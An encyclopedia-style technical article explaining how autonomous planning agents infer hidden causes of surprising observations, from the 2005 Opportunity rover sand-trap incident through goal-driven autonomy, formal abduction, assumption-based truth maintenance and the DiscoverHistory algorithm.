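# Abductive explanation of anomalies in autonomous agents

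## Surprises, hidden causes and the goals an agent sets itself

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Most such agents observe only part of their world, so what happens sometimes differs from what they predicted. An agent can respond with abductive explanation, inferring an unseen cause that would account for the difference. It then takes that cause into account when choosing its actions, or even its goals. The subject belongs mainly to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions in advance. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, introduce it with an incident on Mars in which people inferred the cause.

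The vehicle was Opportunity, one of two NASA rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Molineaux and colleagues place the incident in May 2005, when NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) was working to free the rover, but it had driven into the sand on April 26, while travelling backwards on a planned drive of 90 metres. According to NASA's account, *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005), its wheels began to slip after nearly 40 metres and kept turning for long enough to have covered the remaining distance, though the rover barely moved. It stopped only when its software detected that a turn at the end of the drive had gone wrong. Maimone (2009), in *Planetary Rover Systems*, reports 2 metres of progress for 50 metres of driving.

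Opportunity's own position estimate gave no sign of trouble until then because it was based on counting wheel rotations, and a wheel spinning in sand adds as much to that count as a wheel rolling over rock. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, explain that on ground that looked safe the drivers preferred the fastest mode, in which the rover estimates its position this way and follows a fixed path without examining the terrain ahead. The choice was reasonable, since none of the many ripples on the plain had threatened the rover until that day, and soft ground does not always show in photographs. Spirit, Opportunity's twin, once slipped so badly on a 16-degree slope that it made no progress, then slipped only 20 per cent on a steeper slope a few metres further on, where the surface looked no different.

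The operators could not directly observe the ground under the wheels. They inferred from the missing progress that the rover was stuck in loose soil, and they planned on that basis. For more than a week, engineers tested ways to escape under simulated Martian conditions on Earth. The first command they then sent turned the wheels about two and a half times and moved the rover 2.8 centimetres forward, which matched the trials well. JPL's *NASA's Rovers Continue Martian Missions*, a press release of May 24, reports that the rover had gained 28 centimetres from wheel rotation that would have carried it 48 metres without slippage. It came free in early June, after 192 metres of wheel rotation had moved it one metre, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars*. Its next task was to examine the ripple, because the team wanted to know how it differed from the dozens the rover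 had crossed with ease. By then, the inference about loose soil had led the team to set two goals that the mission did not have before April 26, to escape and to study the ripple.

All of this reasoning took place on Earth. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues note in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the rovers had no onboard symbolic planner, and that humans had to spot ground too weak to bear a rover's weight. Researchers working on abductive explanation try to build agents that carry out the whole process themselves, from failed prediction to new goal.

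### What a planning agent predicts

A symbolic planning agent works with a list of facts that can be true or false. For a rover on a grid of locations, the facts might include "the rover is at L0", "the rover is at L1" and "there is a sand pit at L0". A state assigns true or false to every fact on the list. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Driving from L0 to L1 requires the rover to be at L0, and it makes "the rover is at L0" false and "the rover is at L1" true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. Each action's preconditions must hold at the point in the sequence where the agent carries it out.

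Since the effects are explicit, the agent can calculate the result each step should have. If s is the set of facts true before an action, and the action makes the facts in D false and those in A true, the predicted next state is (s \ D) ∪ A, which is s with D removed and then A added. From that state the agent can work out its expectation, which is what it predicts it will observe after the action. After the drive east, it expects to be at L1.

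Two features of realistic worlds upset this calculation. First, the world may be partially observable, which means that the agent can observe only some of the facts. In the simplified Mars domain that Molineaux and colleagues built for their experiments, a rover can normally observe its location but can never directly observe whether that location is sandy, windy or the site of a pit. These hidden facts matter because the success of an action can depend on them. For example, a rover in a pit does not move when it tries to. Second, the world may contain exogenous events, which have preconditions and effects as actions do, but which nobody chooses. In the same domain, wind can clear the sand off a rover and can also confuse its compass, so that it sets off in the wrong direction. In a companion domain about satellites, a fuel leak drains the reserves and a supernova damages instruments that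 happen to point towards it. Often the agent observes only the consequences of these events.

The agent therefore has to assume something about the facts it cannot observe. Planning for every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since pits alone allow 2³⁶ starting states, about 69 billion, on a six-by-six grid. Molineaux and colleagues point out that a rover that expected a sand pit everywhere might never move. Their agent instead adopts the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not known to be true as false. It starts by treating the ground as firm everywhere and is prepared to revise that assumption. They defend this policy for domains in which the troublesome hidden facts are rarely true. That restriction matters because where pits are common, the default is usually wrong somewhere along the route.

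When the default is wrong, the error tends to show up as a discrepancy, a mismatch between expectation and observation. The rover drives east, expects to be at L1 and observes that it is still at L0. A simple response is replanning, in which the agent makes a new plan for the same goal, starting from its latest observation, without trying to find out why the old plan failed. This is often good enough. It can fail in the case of the pit, because an agent that still assumes the ground at L0 is firm has no reason to prefer a different plan and may order the same drive again. Molineaux and colleagues criticize replanning systems in general for repairing the broken link in a plan without trying to understand why it broke. Looking for the cause has drawbacks too. It takes computation, requires a model of the events that might have occurred, and can produce the wrong answer.

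### Goal-driven autonomy

The planners described so far take their goals as given. Opportunity's operators set new goals, and an agent that is to match them needs some way to do the same. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed a framework for this in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, along with an agent named ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). Goal-driven autonomy adds four steps to an ordinary planner: the agent detects discrepancies, explains them, forms new goals and decides which goals to pursue. They tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation and report that each component contributed to its performance.

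Detection compares what the agent expected with what it observed and yields the discrepancies, if any. The Mars rovers eventually had a numerical version of this step. Their software could estimate movement from the wheels and also by tracking terrain features between camera images. A large gap between the two estimates meant that the wheels were slipping. According to Maimone, such a check stopped Opportunity at 44 per cent slip, 5 metres into a later drive in soft ground, and recovery took one day, compared with five weeks after the earlier incident. Someone still has to decide how large a mismatch counts as a discrepancy. Biesiadecki and colleagues recall that an early limit of 40 per cent slip was too sensitive, and that they later raised it so that the rover would halt only when it was making almost no progress.

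The explanation step takes in the discrepancies along with the current observation and the earlier ones. In a planning agent it also draws on the record of the agent's own actions and on its model of what actions and events can do. It hands on one or more explanations, each a hypothesis about what caused the mismatch: there was a pit at L0 all along, say, or the compass was wrong and the rover drove west into a wall. (DiscoverHistory, the algorithm in the 2012 paper, looks for a whole history of unseen events and initial facts that fits everything the agent has observed.)

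An agent can use such a hypothesis in two ways. Its planner can use it to correct the state, so that the next plan accounts for the pit and begins by digging the rover out. The agent in the 2012 paper uses its explanations only in this way, keeping the tasks it was given and replanning for them. In goal-driven autonomy, the agent also uses the hypothesis when forming goals, which can change what it is trying to do.

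*Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* adapts an example from the 2010 work. A naval convoy is on its way to deliver equipment when an escort vessel encounters an unknown contact. The agent could abandon the mission and send the ships back to port, or hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the contact. Turning back is prudent if the contact is the leading ship of a hostile force, but it needlessly abandons the mission if the contact is a fishing boat off its usual grounds. The agent therefore needs a good explanation of what the contact is and why it is there to choose a suitable goal.

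Some discrepancies do not require a new goal. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues describe agents that form goals to remove the cause of a discrepancy, but they insist that not every discrepancy is a problem. For example, a rover that ends a drive a few centimetres from where it expected to be may have good reasons to carry on.

Goal management comes last. The agent must choose which of its existing and newly formed goals to pass to the planner, and it may add, drop or modify goals. Opportunity's team also had to order its goals. The rover was heading south, where the scientists expected the best science, and the new goals delayed that trip without cancelling it. The team's order was to free the rover, examine the sand closely, and then make what the mission's lead scientist, Steve Squyres, described as a cautious set of moves to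 get back on the way southward. Once the planner has the revised goals, it produces a new plan with new expectations, and anomaly detection starts again.

### Abduction

Inferring loose soil from a rover's failure to advance is an example of abduction, which is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce brought abduction into modern logic in the later nineteenth century and distinguished it from deduction and induction. Suppose that heavy rain at night always leaves the grass wet in the morning. Someone who hears heavy rain and concludes, without looking, that the grass will be wet is making a deduction, and the conclusion must be true if the rule holds and it did rain. Someone who finds the grass wet after each of thirty rainy nights and concludes that heavy rain always wets it is making an induction,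 from cases to a general rule. Someone who sees wet grass in the morning and concludes that it rained is making an abduction. This inference goes from effect to cause and may be wrong, because dew and sprinklers also wet grass.

In 1903 Peirce gave abduction a general form. Someone observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Opportunity's wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but the rover moved only 2. That would be surprising on firm ground but expected in deep, loose sand, which gives a reason to suspect loose sand. Other hypotheses might also explain it. Spirit, for example, had once stopped because a potato-sized rock jammed one of its wheels. But a jam like that stalls the motor, and Opportunity's wheels kept turning, which counts against a jam. Much of abduction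 consists of comparing rival hypotheses in this way, and no number of comparisons makes the favoured hypothesis certain.

Peirce came to describe abduction as guessing. He thought that even a well-prepared mind guesses wrong more often than right, though it does far better than chance, and that a hypothesis should have testable consequences. The engineers tested theirs with a first short movement of the wheels, and the rover moved as the trials on Earth had led them to predict.

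Artificial intelligence has mostly kept to Peirce's earlier and narrower notion, in which the reasoner explains an observation with a rule it already knows, as with the rain and the grass. Logicians have since made this notion precise by requiring that the hypothesis be consistent with the background knowledge and that the two together imply the observation. A planning agent's known rules are its descriptions of actions and events, so it can infer a sand pit only if someone has already given it that concept.

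### Explaining to oneself and explaining to others

Much of the recent literature on explanation in artificial intelligence instead concerns how a system can make its decisions understandable to people. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and argued that designers of such systems should learn from how people explain things to one another. In the everyday explanations he discusses, one person explains a decision to another. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect one or two causes, not the complete list, and a good answer depends on what they already believe.

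An agent trying to find out why it has not moved has no explainee, so its explanation can be long, dull or hard to put into words, provided that it accounts for the observations and that plans and goals based on it work out. Miller also discusses abductive reasoning, as one of the ways in which people arrive at causes. But explaining something to a person and explaining it for the agent's own use have different aims, as the rovers' slip check shows. Biesiadecki and colleagues mention that when a drive halted early, the reason for halting, such as too much slip, was available to the rover's command sequences. That reason is enough to tell an operator why the rover stopped, but it leaves open why the wheels were slipping, which an agent must work out by abduction before it can choose a sensible goal.

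## Reasoning from assumptions about what was not seen

A program can carry out abduction only if its designer has spelled out what counts as explaining an observation. The standard definition in logic uses three things: a theory T, containing the rules and facts that the reasoner takes as given; an observation O that needs explaining; and a set A of permitted assumptions, which the reasoner may suppose without having observed or deduced them. In the form that Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, give it, a set of assumptions E taken from A explains O if

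- T ∪ E ⊨ O, and
- T ∪ E is consistent.

The first condition requires T and E together to entail O, which means that O is true in every situation where everything in T and E is true. The second requires that at least one such situation exists. Without the second condition, any contradictory set of assumptions would count as an explanation of any observation, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

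Tudor and colleagues add that no rule in T should have a permitted assumption as its conclusion, so that the reasoner can only suppose it. If T had a rule that any bulb older than five years is dead, the reasoner could deduce "the bulb is dead" from the bulb's age, and the age would be the better candidate for an assumption. Theorist, a reasoning framework set out in *Explanation and Prediction*, also separates the given formulae from the possible hypotheses, but a hypothesis there can be a pattern with a blank in it, so the designer does not have to list every assumption. For a Mars rover, the pattern "there is a sand pit at X" would supply one assumption for each location on the map.

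Most definitions add that an explanation should be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would explain the observations. This rules out unnecessary assumptions, such as blaming a dark room on a dead bulb and an open window when the bulb is enough. It does not guarantee the fewest assumptions. Suppose the lamp is out, the radio is silent and the electric clock has stopped. A power cut explains all three, but so does the combination of a dead bulb, a switched-off radio and a broken clock. That combination is also minimal, because removing any part of it leaves an observation unexplained.

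### A dark room

Someone enters a room at night and finds it dark. The room has one lamp. T contains the rule that the lamp gives no light if its bulb is dead, if there is no power, or if its switch is open, which breaks the circuit. T also contains the rule that the room is dark if the lamp gives no light. The permitted assumptions are a dead bulb, no power and an open switch. These three assumptions can be combined in eight ways, counting the empty set.

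| Assumptions | Does darkness follow? | Consistent with a playing radio? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Dead bulb | Yes | Yes |
| No power | Yes | No |
| Open switch | Yes | Yes |
| Dead bulb, no power | Yes | No |
| Dead bulb, open switch | Yes | Yes |
| No power, open switch | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | No |

At first, seven of the eight sets explain the darkness, and the three that contain a single assumption are minimal. Then the visitor hears a radio, which runs off the same supply as the lamp. The theory now includes the fact that the radio is playing and the rule that it cannot play without power. Every set that includes a power cut contradicts this theory, so the minimal explanations are now the dead bulb and the open switch. Adding a fact can therefore rule out a previously good explanation, but it cannot invalidate a valid deduction.

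Here, the fact that the radio is playing is in T, so explanations must not contradict it. If it were in O, they would also have to entail it, which neither a dead bulb nor an open switch does. There would then be no explanation unless A also included the assumption that somebody had turned the radio on. A designer therefore has to decide which observations need a cause and which ones explanations must only be consistent with. For an agent, a natural division is to look for causes of discrepancies and require only consistency with its other observations.

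The definition also makes the bulb and the switch equally good explanations. To prefer one, the reasoner needs more information, such as another observation or an estimate of how often bulbs fail.

### Keeping track of sets of assumptions

Rechecking every combination of assumptions after each observation soon becomes wasteful. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records how a program's conclusions depend on one another, so the program can withdraw a conclusion that no longer has support and reinstate it later without working it out again. Early systems kept only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which made it hard to compare two equally plausible explanations or return to one after switching to the other. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a system that keeps all the alternative sets of beliefs at once by attaching to each statement the sets of assumptions under which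 it holds.

The problem-solving program passes its assumptions and justifications to this system. A justification records that one statement follows from certain others together. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment. Each statement has a label, which is a list of environments, and the system ensures that every label meets four requirements. Each environment in the label must be free of contradiction, and the statement must follow from it. No environment in the label may contain another. The label must also be complete, so that any consistent environment from which the statement follows either appears in it or contains one that does. Together, these requirements amount to the definition of abduction with minimality added. If the justifications contain all the relevant rules, the label of "the room is dark" is the list of its minimal explanations.

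In the example, the label of "the room is dark" starts as {dead bulb}, {no power}, {open switch}, and the label of "the radio is silent" is {no power}. When the visitor hears the radio, the program adds "the radio is playing" as a premise, which holds under any assumptions, and a justification that derives a contradiction from "the radio is playing" and "the radio is silent". The system traces the contradiction back to {no power} and records that set as a *nogood*, a combination of assumptions that cannot all hold. It then removes {no power} from the label of "the room is dark", which leaves {dead bulb} and {open switch}. It does not have to examine the three larger sets that include {no power}, because any set that contains a nogood is also contradictory.

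Radios can also run on batteries, so a careful designer would make "the radio runs off the mains" a fourth assumption. The radio's silence would then follow only from {no power, mains radio}, and hearing music would make that pair a nogood. The power cut would remain a possible explanation, but it could not be combined with the assumption of a mains radio. If the visitor then finds that the radio has no batteries, "mains radio" becomes a premise, the nogood shrinks to {no power}, and the power cut is ruled out. At each step the system changes only the labels that the new information affects.

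When such a system is used for abduction, the program has to store the observed darkness separately from the darkness that the rules predict. If it recorded "the room is dark" as a premise because the visitor can see that it is, the statement's label would contain the empty environment. The empty set is a subset of every other set, so the minimality requirement would then delete all the other environments, and the explanations would be lost.

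De Kleer used a deliberately awkward puzzle to measure the benefit of storing results. Three unknowns could each be 0 or 1, each was the input to its own slow calculation, and the answers had to satisfy two constraints. Trying all eight combinations from scratch took 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which abandons a line of search when it meets a contradiction and returns to the latest choice, took 14. Eight of those were unnecessary, because there are only six different calculations, and a system that stores its results does each one only once.

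De Kleer says that his system, which keeps every explanation, suits tasks that call for all or many of the solutions, and that finding just one with it takes extra effort to control. With n assumptions, the system may have to keep apart as many as 2ⁿ consistent combinations. An agent that needs one good guess about why it has not moved may therefore have little use for a complete list, though having another explanation ready helps if a later observation rules out the first.

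The same method can also start from the assumption that nothing is broken, as in De Kleer's earlier program LOCAL, which found faults in electronic circuits. LOCAL assumed that each component was working and predicted the resulting voltages and currents. If a measurement contradicted a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction was false, so the fault lay among the components concerned. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about the components not yet checked. This kind of diagnosis requires knowing only how working components behave, so it may locate a fault without explaining the symptom, whereas the abductive definition requires the assumed fault to entail what was seen.

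### Abduction in answer-set programming

Current work often expresses abduction in answer-set programming. A programmer writes rules, and a solver returns answer sets, each a collection of statements that the rules support without contradiction. One program can have several answer sets. To let the solver assume a statement p, the programmer invents an opposite, *neg_p*, and adds two rules: p holds if *neg_p* cannot be shown, and *neg_p* holds if p cannot be shown. These rules support p in one answer set and *neg_p* in another.

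For the dark room, three such pairs give eight answer sets, one for each row of the table. A constraint that the room must be dark removes the set with no assumptions. The rule about the radio removes four more, leaving the dead bulb, the open switch, and both. The set with both is not minimal, so the programmer must also state a preference for fewer assumptions.

Many answer-set solvers begin by writing out every rule for every object it could apply to. Tudor and colleagues argue that this keeps them from scaling to large bodies of knowledge, and they advocate s(CASP), a system that one of them helped to develop. It starts from a query and works backwards through the rules. To explain why the room is dark, it can try the rule about the bulb, assume that the bulb is dead and return an answer containing only what supports the conclusion, without deciding anything about the switch. A single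 declaration marks a statement as a permitted assumption, and the system adds the pair of rules itself. It can also print the chain of rules that led to the answer, so people can follow the reasoning without extra work. Tudor and colleagues illustrate this with a range of applications, but they do not measure how quickly the system finds explanations for a robot in the middle of a task.

### Events in time

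The rules about the lamp relate facts that hold at the same moment. An agent also needs to reason about what happened earlier, and the event calculus is a logic for this. It describes which facts an event initiates and which it terminates. A fact holds at a time if it held at the start or an earlier event initiated it, and no event has terminated it since. From known events, an agent can deduce what should be true now. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, treated explanation in the event calculus as abduction, with unseen events among the permitted assumptions. Arias and colleagues have built an event-calculus reasoner on s(CASP). According to Tudor and colleagues, other groups have used it to model avionics and medical devices and to check the requirements for aircraft systems.

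Suppose the lamp has a pull cord, which looks the same whether the switch is open or closed. At eight o'clock a household robot sees that the lamp is lit. At five past, it pulls the cord, the lamp goes out, and the robot leaves the room. It returns at nine and pulls the cord again, expecting light, but the room stays dark.

The robot saw the lamp lit at eight, so it can deduce that the bulb was sound, the power was on and the switch was closed. Its two pulls should have opened the switch and closed it again, leaving the lamp lit. A single unseen event before nine is enough to explain why the lamp is dark. The bulb may have failed, the power may have failed, or somebody else may have pulled the cord, so that the robot's own pull at nine opened the switch instead of closing it. The exact minute makes no difference, provided that the event falls between the robot's two pulls. The robot therefore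 needs to record only the order of events, and does not have to treat each possible minute as a separate explanation. A bulb that was dead all along would also explain the dark lamp at nine, but the robot can rule this out because it saw the lamp lit at eight.

The alternative to assuming events after a surprise is to keep track of every possible state from the beginning. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, represent what an agent believes as a set b of states that might be the actual one. When the agent performs an action α, it works out prog(b, α), the set of states that α could produce from any state in b. When it then makes an observation o, it keeps only S(o), the states compatible with o. Its new belief is

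b′ = prog(b, α) ∩ S(o),

a step called filtering. In the simplest model of the lamp, in which nothing happens in the robot's absence, b contains a single state after the first pull: open switch, sound bulb, power on. The second pull turns it into closed switch, sound bulb, power on. In that state the lamp is lit, so it is not among the states compatible with darkness, and b′ is empty. The robot has run out of states to believe in, and filtering alone gives it no way to get any back.

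If its model allows at most one unseen event while it is away, the robot has four possible states before the second pull instead of one. Three of these leave the bulb dark after the pull, and they correspond to the three explanations. The robot can also reason backwards, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call postdiction. It collects the earlier states from which its action could have led to one of the states it now considers possible. It concludes that just before nine the switch was already closed, the bulb was dead, or the power was off.

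Filtering and postdiction yield states, while an explanation in terms of events yields a history. A robot that concludes "somebody pulled the cord", rather than just "the switch was closed", learns that someone else has been in the house, and might adopt a new goal if it has security duties. Keeping track of every possible state also takes more work as the number of hidden facts grows, and the agent has to do that work even when nothing surprising happens. An agent that waits for a discrepancy searches the past only when there is something to explain, but it has to do so just when it needs to act.

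Probabilities can rank explanations that logic alone cannot choose between. Suppose that each hour there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody pulls the cord and a 0.1 per cent chance that the bulb fails. A playing radio has already ruled out a power failure. If we ignore the small chance that both events occurred, the cord is twenty times as likely as the bulb to be the cause, with a probability of about 95 per cent. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, which assigns a probability to each possible state and updates it after every action and observation. The result depends on the accuracy of the two rates, and few robots have reliable figures for how often people pull cords.

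### Diagnosis as planning

In research on diagnosis, the hypotheses are often sequences of actions. McIlraith (1998) describes explanatory diagnosis as conjecturing actions to explain observations. In the paper that introduced DiscoverHistory, Molineaux and colleagues group McIlraith's paper with work that searches for consistent histories by assuming faulty actions or different initial facts.

Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith took up the idea of diagnosis as planning in 2010. In the lamp example, the planner starts from what the robot knew at eight, its "goal" is the darkness at nine, and the robot's two pulls stay fixed in their places. The planner may insert unseen events between them. Any plan that ends in a dark room is a candidate explanation, and a shortest one assumes the fewest unseen events. Researchers can then use decades of work on fast planners, and the agent can plan and explain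 with the same descriptions of actions and events.

A planner, however, chooses its steps, whereas many events happen automatically when their conditions are met. Suppose a circuit breaker cuts the power whenever the heater and the kettle run together, and the robot knows both were on at half past eight. The power must then have failed. A planner that treats the breaker's tripping as an optional step could still return a history in which the heater and kettle ran, the breaker did not trip, and somebody pulled the cord. This is the main objection Molineaux and colleagues make to the earlier work, which represents exogenous events as actions by nature or by another agent. In their own model, an event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, and DiscoverHistory rejects any history that omits an event that had to happen. A designer could instead include the breaker's tripping in the effects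 of every action that might cause it, but Molineaux and colleagues point out that such a model can grow exponentially with the number of events, because one event can trigger another.

A robot must also go on explaining as it acts. Gspandl and colleagues combined diagnosis with execution in *Belief management for high-level robot programs* (2011), and Molineaux and colleagues accept that such work comes closer to what an agent needs. They criticise it, however, for being unable to take back an event it had assumed. If the robot has concluded that the bulb failed, and the lamp lights up at the next pull of the cord, it should conclude that the bulb never failed. A system that can only add events would have to suppose that somebody changed the bulb. These are the judgements of competitors, and Molineaux and colleagues did not run any of the earlier systems because, they said, none could handle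 the events in their test domains.

### ARTUE's first explainer

ARTUE, the agent that Molineaux and colleagues presented along with goal-driven autonomy in 2010, already had an explanation component. That component was still part of a design that beat an off-line planner in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2012). The clearest evidence of its limits comes from the DiscoverHistory paper, which shares two authors with the earlier work. The paper presents DiscoverHistory as an extension of that work that treats exogenous events in a more principled way and can reason over a longer history.

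The length of that stretch affects which explanations the agent can rule out. An agent that considers only its latest step may accept that the bulb was dead all along, because nothing it saw at nine contradicts this. If it also considers the lit lamp at eight, it can rule that explanation out. A longer history therefore makes explanations more reliable, but it also includes more points at which an unseen event might have occurred, so the agent has more hypotheses to search.

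### How hard the search can become

Twenty permitted assumptions can be combined in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. A good method may avoid checking most of these combinations, so the number of assumptions alone does not determine how hard abduction is. Bylander and colleagues in 1991, and Eiter and Gottlob in 1995, studied when such methods exist.

Finding an explanation is easy when the rules are like those for the lamp, where certain statements together imply another, and the assumptions never contradict one another. The reasoner begins by assuming everything. If the observation does not follow even then, there is no explanation. If it does, the reasoner drops the assumptions one at a time, putting one back only when the observation no longer follows without it. In the dark room example, before the radio is introduced, it would drop the dead bulb, then the power cut,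 and keep the open switch. This takes four checks for three assumptions and 41 for 40. The remaining assumptions form a minimal explanation, but which one the reasoner finds depends on the order in which it drops them.

The method fails once some assumptions exclude others, because the reasoner can no longer begin with all of them. Even deciding whether any explanation exists can then be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". A satisfiability problem can be turned into abduction by treating "x is true" and "x is false" as assumptions that exclude each other, doing the same for every other variable, and treating each condition as an observation that any one of its alternatives would explain. An explanation of all the observations exists exactly when the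 satisfiability problem has a solution. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Finding the explanation with the fewest assumptions is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check), even when no assumptions exclude each other. If each possible fault accounts for some of the symptoms, the reasoner has to find the smallest group of faults that covers all of them, which is the set-cover problem. An agent that prefers the history with the fewest unseen events has to solve this problem, which is harder than finding just any explanation.

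Rules of unrestricted form make the problem even harder. The reasoner must find assumptions under which the observation holds *however* the remaining unknowns turn out, so even checking one candidate can take a long search. Problems of this form belong to a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP, and they can no longer be solved with one run of a fast satisfiability solver, the usual method for NP-complete problems.

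These results describe the worst case. A rover on a small map may still find an explanation quickly, but no designer can promise a quick, complete and simplest answer for every situation. An agent that must act in time has to give something up, usually completeness. If 100 different unseen events are possible, there are 100 explanations with one event, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three, before counting the orders in which the events might have happened. Trying the shortest explanations first and stopping at a fixed limit keeps the search manageable. Molineaux and colleagues did this in their experiments, allowing at most seven successive changes to the agent's account of the past. The agent then misses any explanation beyond the limit.

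## How DiscoverHistory reconstructs a hidden past

DiscoverHistory explains a surprising observation by revising the agent's existing account of the past, which consists of its observations, its actions and the events that its model predicted. It looks for the fewest changes that would make this account agree with the new observation. Molineaux and colleagues presented the algorithm in 2012 along with DHAgent, an agent that plans from the repaired account. They call explanation an inversion of planning, since a planner reasons from actions and events to their effects, and an explainer reasons from effects back to the events behind them. Both can therefore use the same descriptions of actions and events.

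### Events that cannot fail to happen

The model divides facts into observable and hidden ones. Each observation shows the agent every observable fact that is true, so it can take the rest to be false.

An event occurs as soon as all its preconditions hold. Each of the agent's actions may trigger events, which may trigger further events, and so on until no event's preconditions hold. The agent receives its next observation only after this process ends, so it may see the result of a long chain of events without seeing any of the events themselves.

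Designers describe a world for DHAgent in PDDL+, a planning language with separate constructs for actions and events. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) defines plans in PDDL+ as containing actions but no events, so an agent must calculate the events itself to predict what its plan will lead to.

In the rover domain of the 2012 experiments, a drive consists of an action and an event. The action, *navigate*, only starts an attempt to move. The event, *Rover-Moves*, then takes the rover from L0 to L1 if the rover is at L0 and attempting to move east, and there is no pit at L0. A rover can therefore carry out the action and stay where it is. In the model, the action has not failed, because the rover did attempt to move, but the expected event did not follow.

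Events are deterministic, so the complete starting state and the agent's actions determine everything else. Molineaux and colleagues point out that all the unpredictability in such a world comes from hidden facts. Therefore, if the model is complete and the observations are correct, every surprise results from a hidden fact that the agent had wrong at the start. Determinism also means that once the agent has supposed a hidden fact, it can work out exactly when the resulting events must have occurred, which leaves fewer histories to consider.

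### A history made of occurrences

An occurrence pairs something that happened with the point at which it happened. It is either an observation (obs, t), an action (a, t) or an event (e, t). The points t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on are ordered (t₁ ≺ t₂) but have no clock times.

An explanation is a pair χ = (C, R). C is a set of occurrences that includes all the agent's observations and actions, and may include any number of events. R is a partial ordering of C, so it doesn't have to order every pair of occurrences. The agent is sure of its observations and actions and the order they came in, but it infers the events.

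To compare occurrences, the algorithm needs to know what each one implies about the world just before and just after it. Molineaux and colleagues define two relations for this:

- *knownbefore*(p, o) holds if p is a precondition of the action or event o. If o is an observation, it holds if p is among the things observed.
- *knownafter*(p, o) holds if p is an effect of the action or event o. If o is an observation, it again holds if p is among the things observed.

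In both relations, p can be a fact or its negation, such as "the rover is at L0" or "the rover is not at L1". An occurrence is *relevant* to a fact if it implies that the fact is true or false before or after the occurrence.

The table applies these relations to a rover that tries to drive out of a pit it does not know about. It shows only the relevant facts from the agent's account just after the drive.

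| Point | Occurrence | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | First observation | – | No pit at L0 (closed-world assumption) |
| t₁ | Latest observation before the drive | Rover at L0, not at L1 | Rover at L0, not at L1 |
| t₂ | Action: navigate towards L1 | – | Rover attempting to move east |
| t₃ | Predicted event: Rover-Moves | Rover at L0 and attempting to move east, no pit at L0 | Rover at L1, not at L0, no longer attempting to move |
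| t₄ | Observation after the drive | Rover at L0, not at L1 | Rover at L0, not at L1 |

The account includes the event at t₃ because the agent predicted it. Under the closed-world assumption there was no pit, so all three preconditions held and the event had to occur.

### Inconsistency

An inconsistency is a triple (p, o, o′) in which p is false after o, o′ requires p to be true or is an observation that it is, and no occurrence between them is relevant to p. The last condition allows for change, so a rover observed at L0 and later at L1 presents no inconsistency if the history includes a move between the two observations.

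The table contains two inconsistencies between the predicted event at t₃ and the observation at t₄, both caused by a single wrong prediction. The predicted event leaves the rover at L1 and not at L0, but the rover is observed at L0 and not at L1.

These inconsistencies are also discrepancies, because the agent's latest observation contradicts something it had predicted. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) treats discrepancies in general as inconsistencies between the most recent observation and an earlier occurrence. An inconsistency can also arise between two past occurrences while the algorithm is rewriting the history, without a new unexpected observation.

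### Four conditions for a plausible history

Removing the contradictions is not enough to make a history acceptable. Molineaux and colleagues call an explanation plausible only if it meets four conditions.

1. *It contains no inconsistencies.* Otherwise it either conflicts with something the agent observed or requires a fact to change with nothing to change it.
2. *Every event has a proximate cause*, an occurrence immediately before it that made one of its preconditions true. If nothing relevant changed just before the event, its preconditions must already have held, and the event should have happened earlier.
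3. *Simultaneous occurrences do not contradict each other.* One action can trigger several events at the same point, but they cannot need opposite values of a fact beforehand or leave opposite values afterwards.
4. *If all the preconditions of an event hold at some point, the event is in the history at that point.* In this model events are not optional.

The household circuit breaker, which trips whenever the heater and the kettle run together, shows how the second condition differs from the fourth. Suppose both appliances have been running since 8:30. A history in which the breaker never trips violates the fourth condition. A history in which it trips at 8:40, just after somebody opens a window, violates the second, because opening a window does not trip a breaker.

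In *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain*, Molineaux and Aha (2015) explain that actions, observations, and assumptions about the starting state need no proximate cause. An action happens because an agent intends it, not as soon as it becomes possible. The other two have no trigger in the model.

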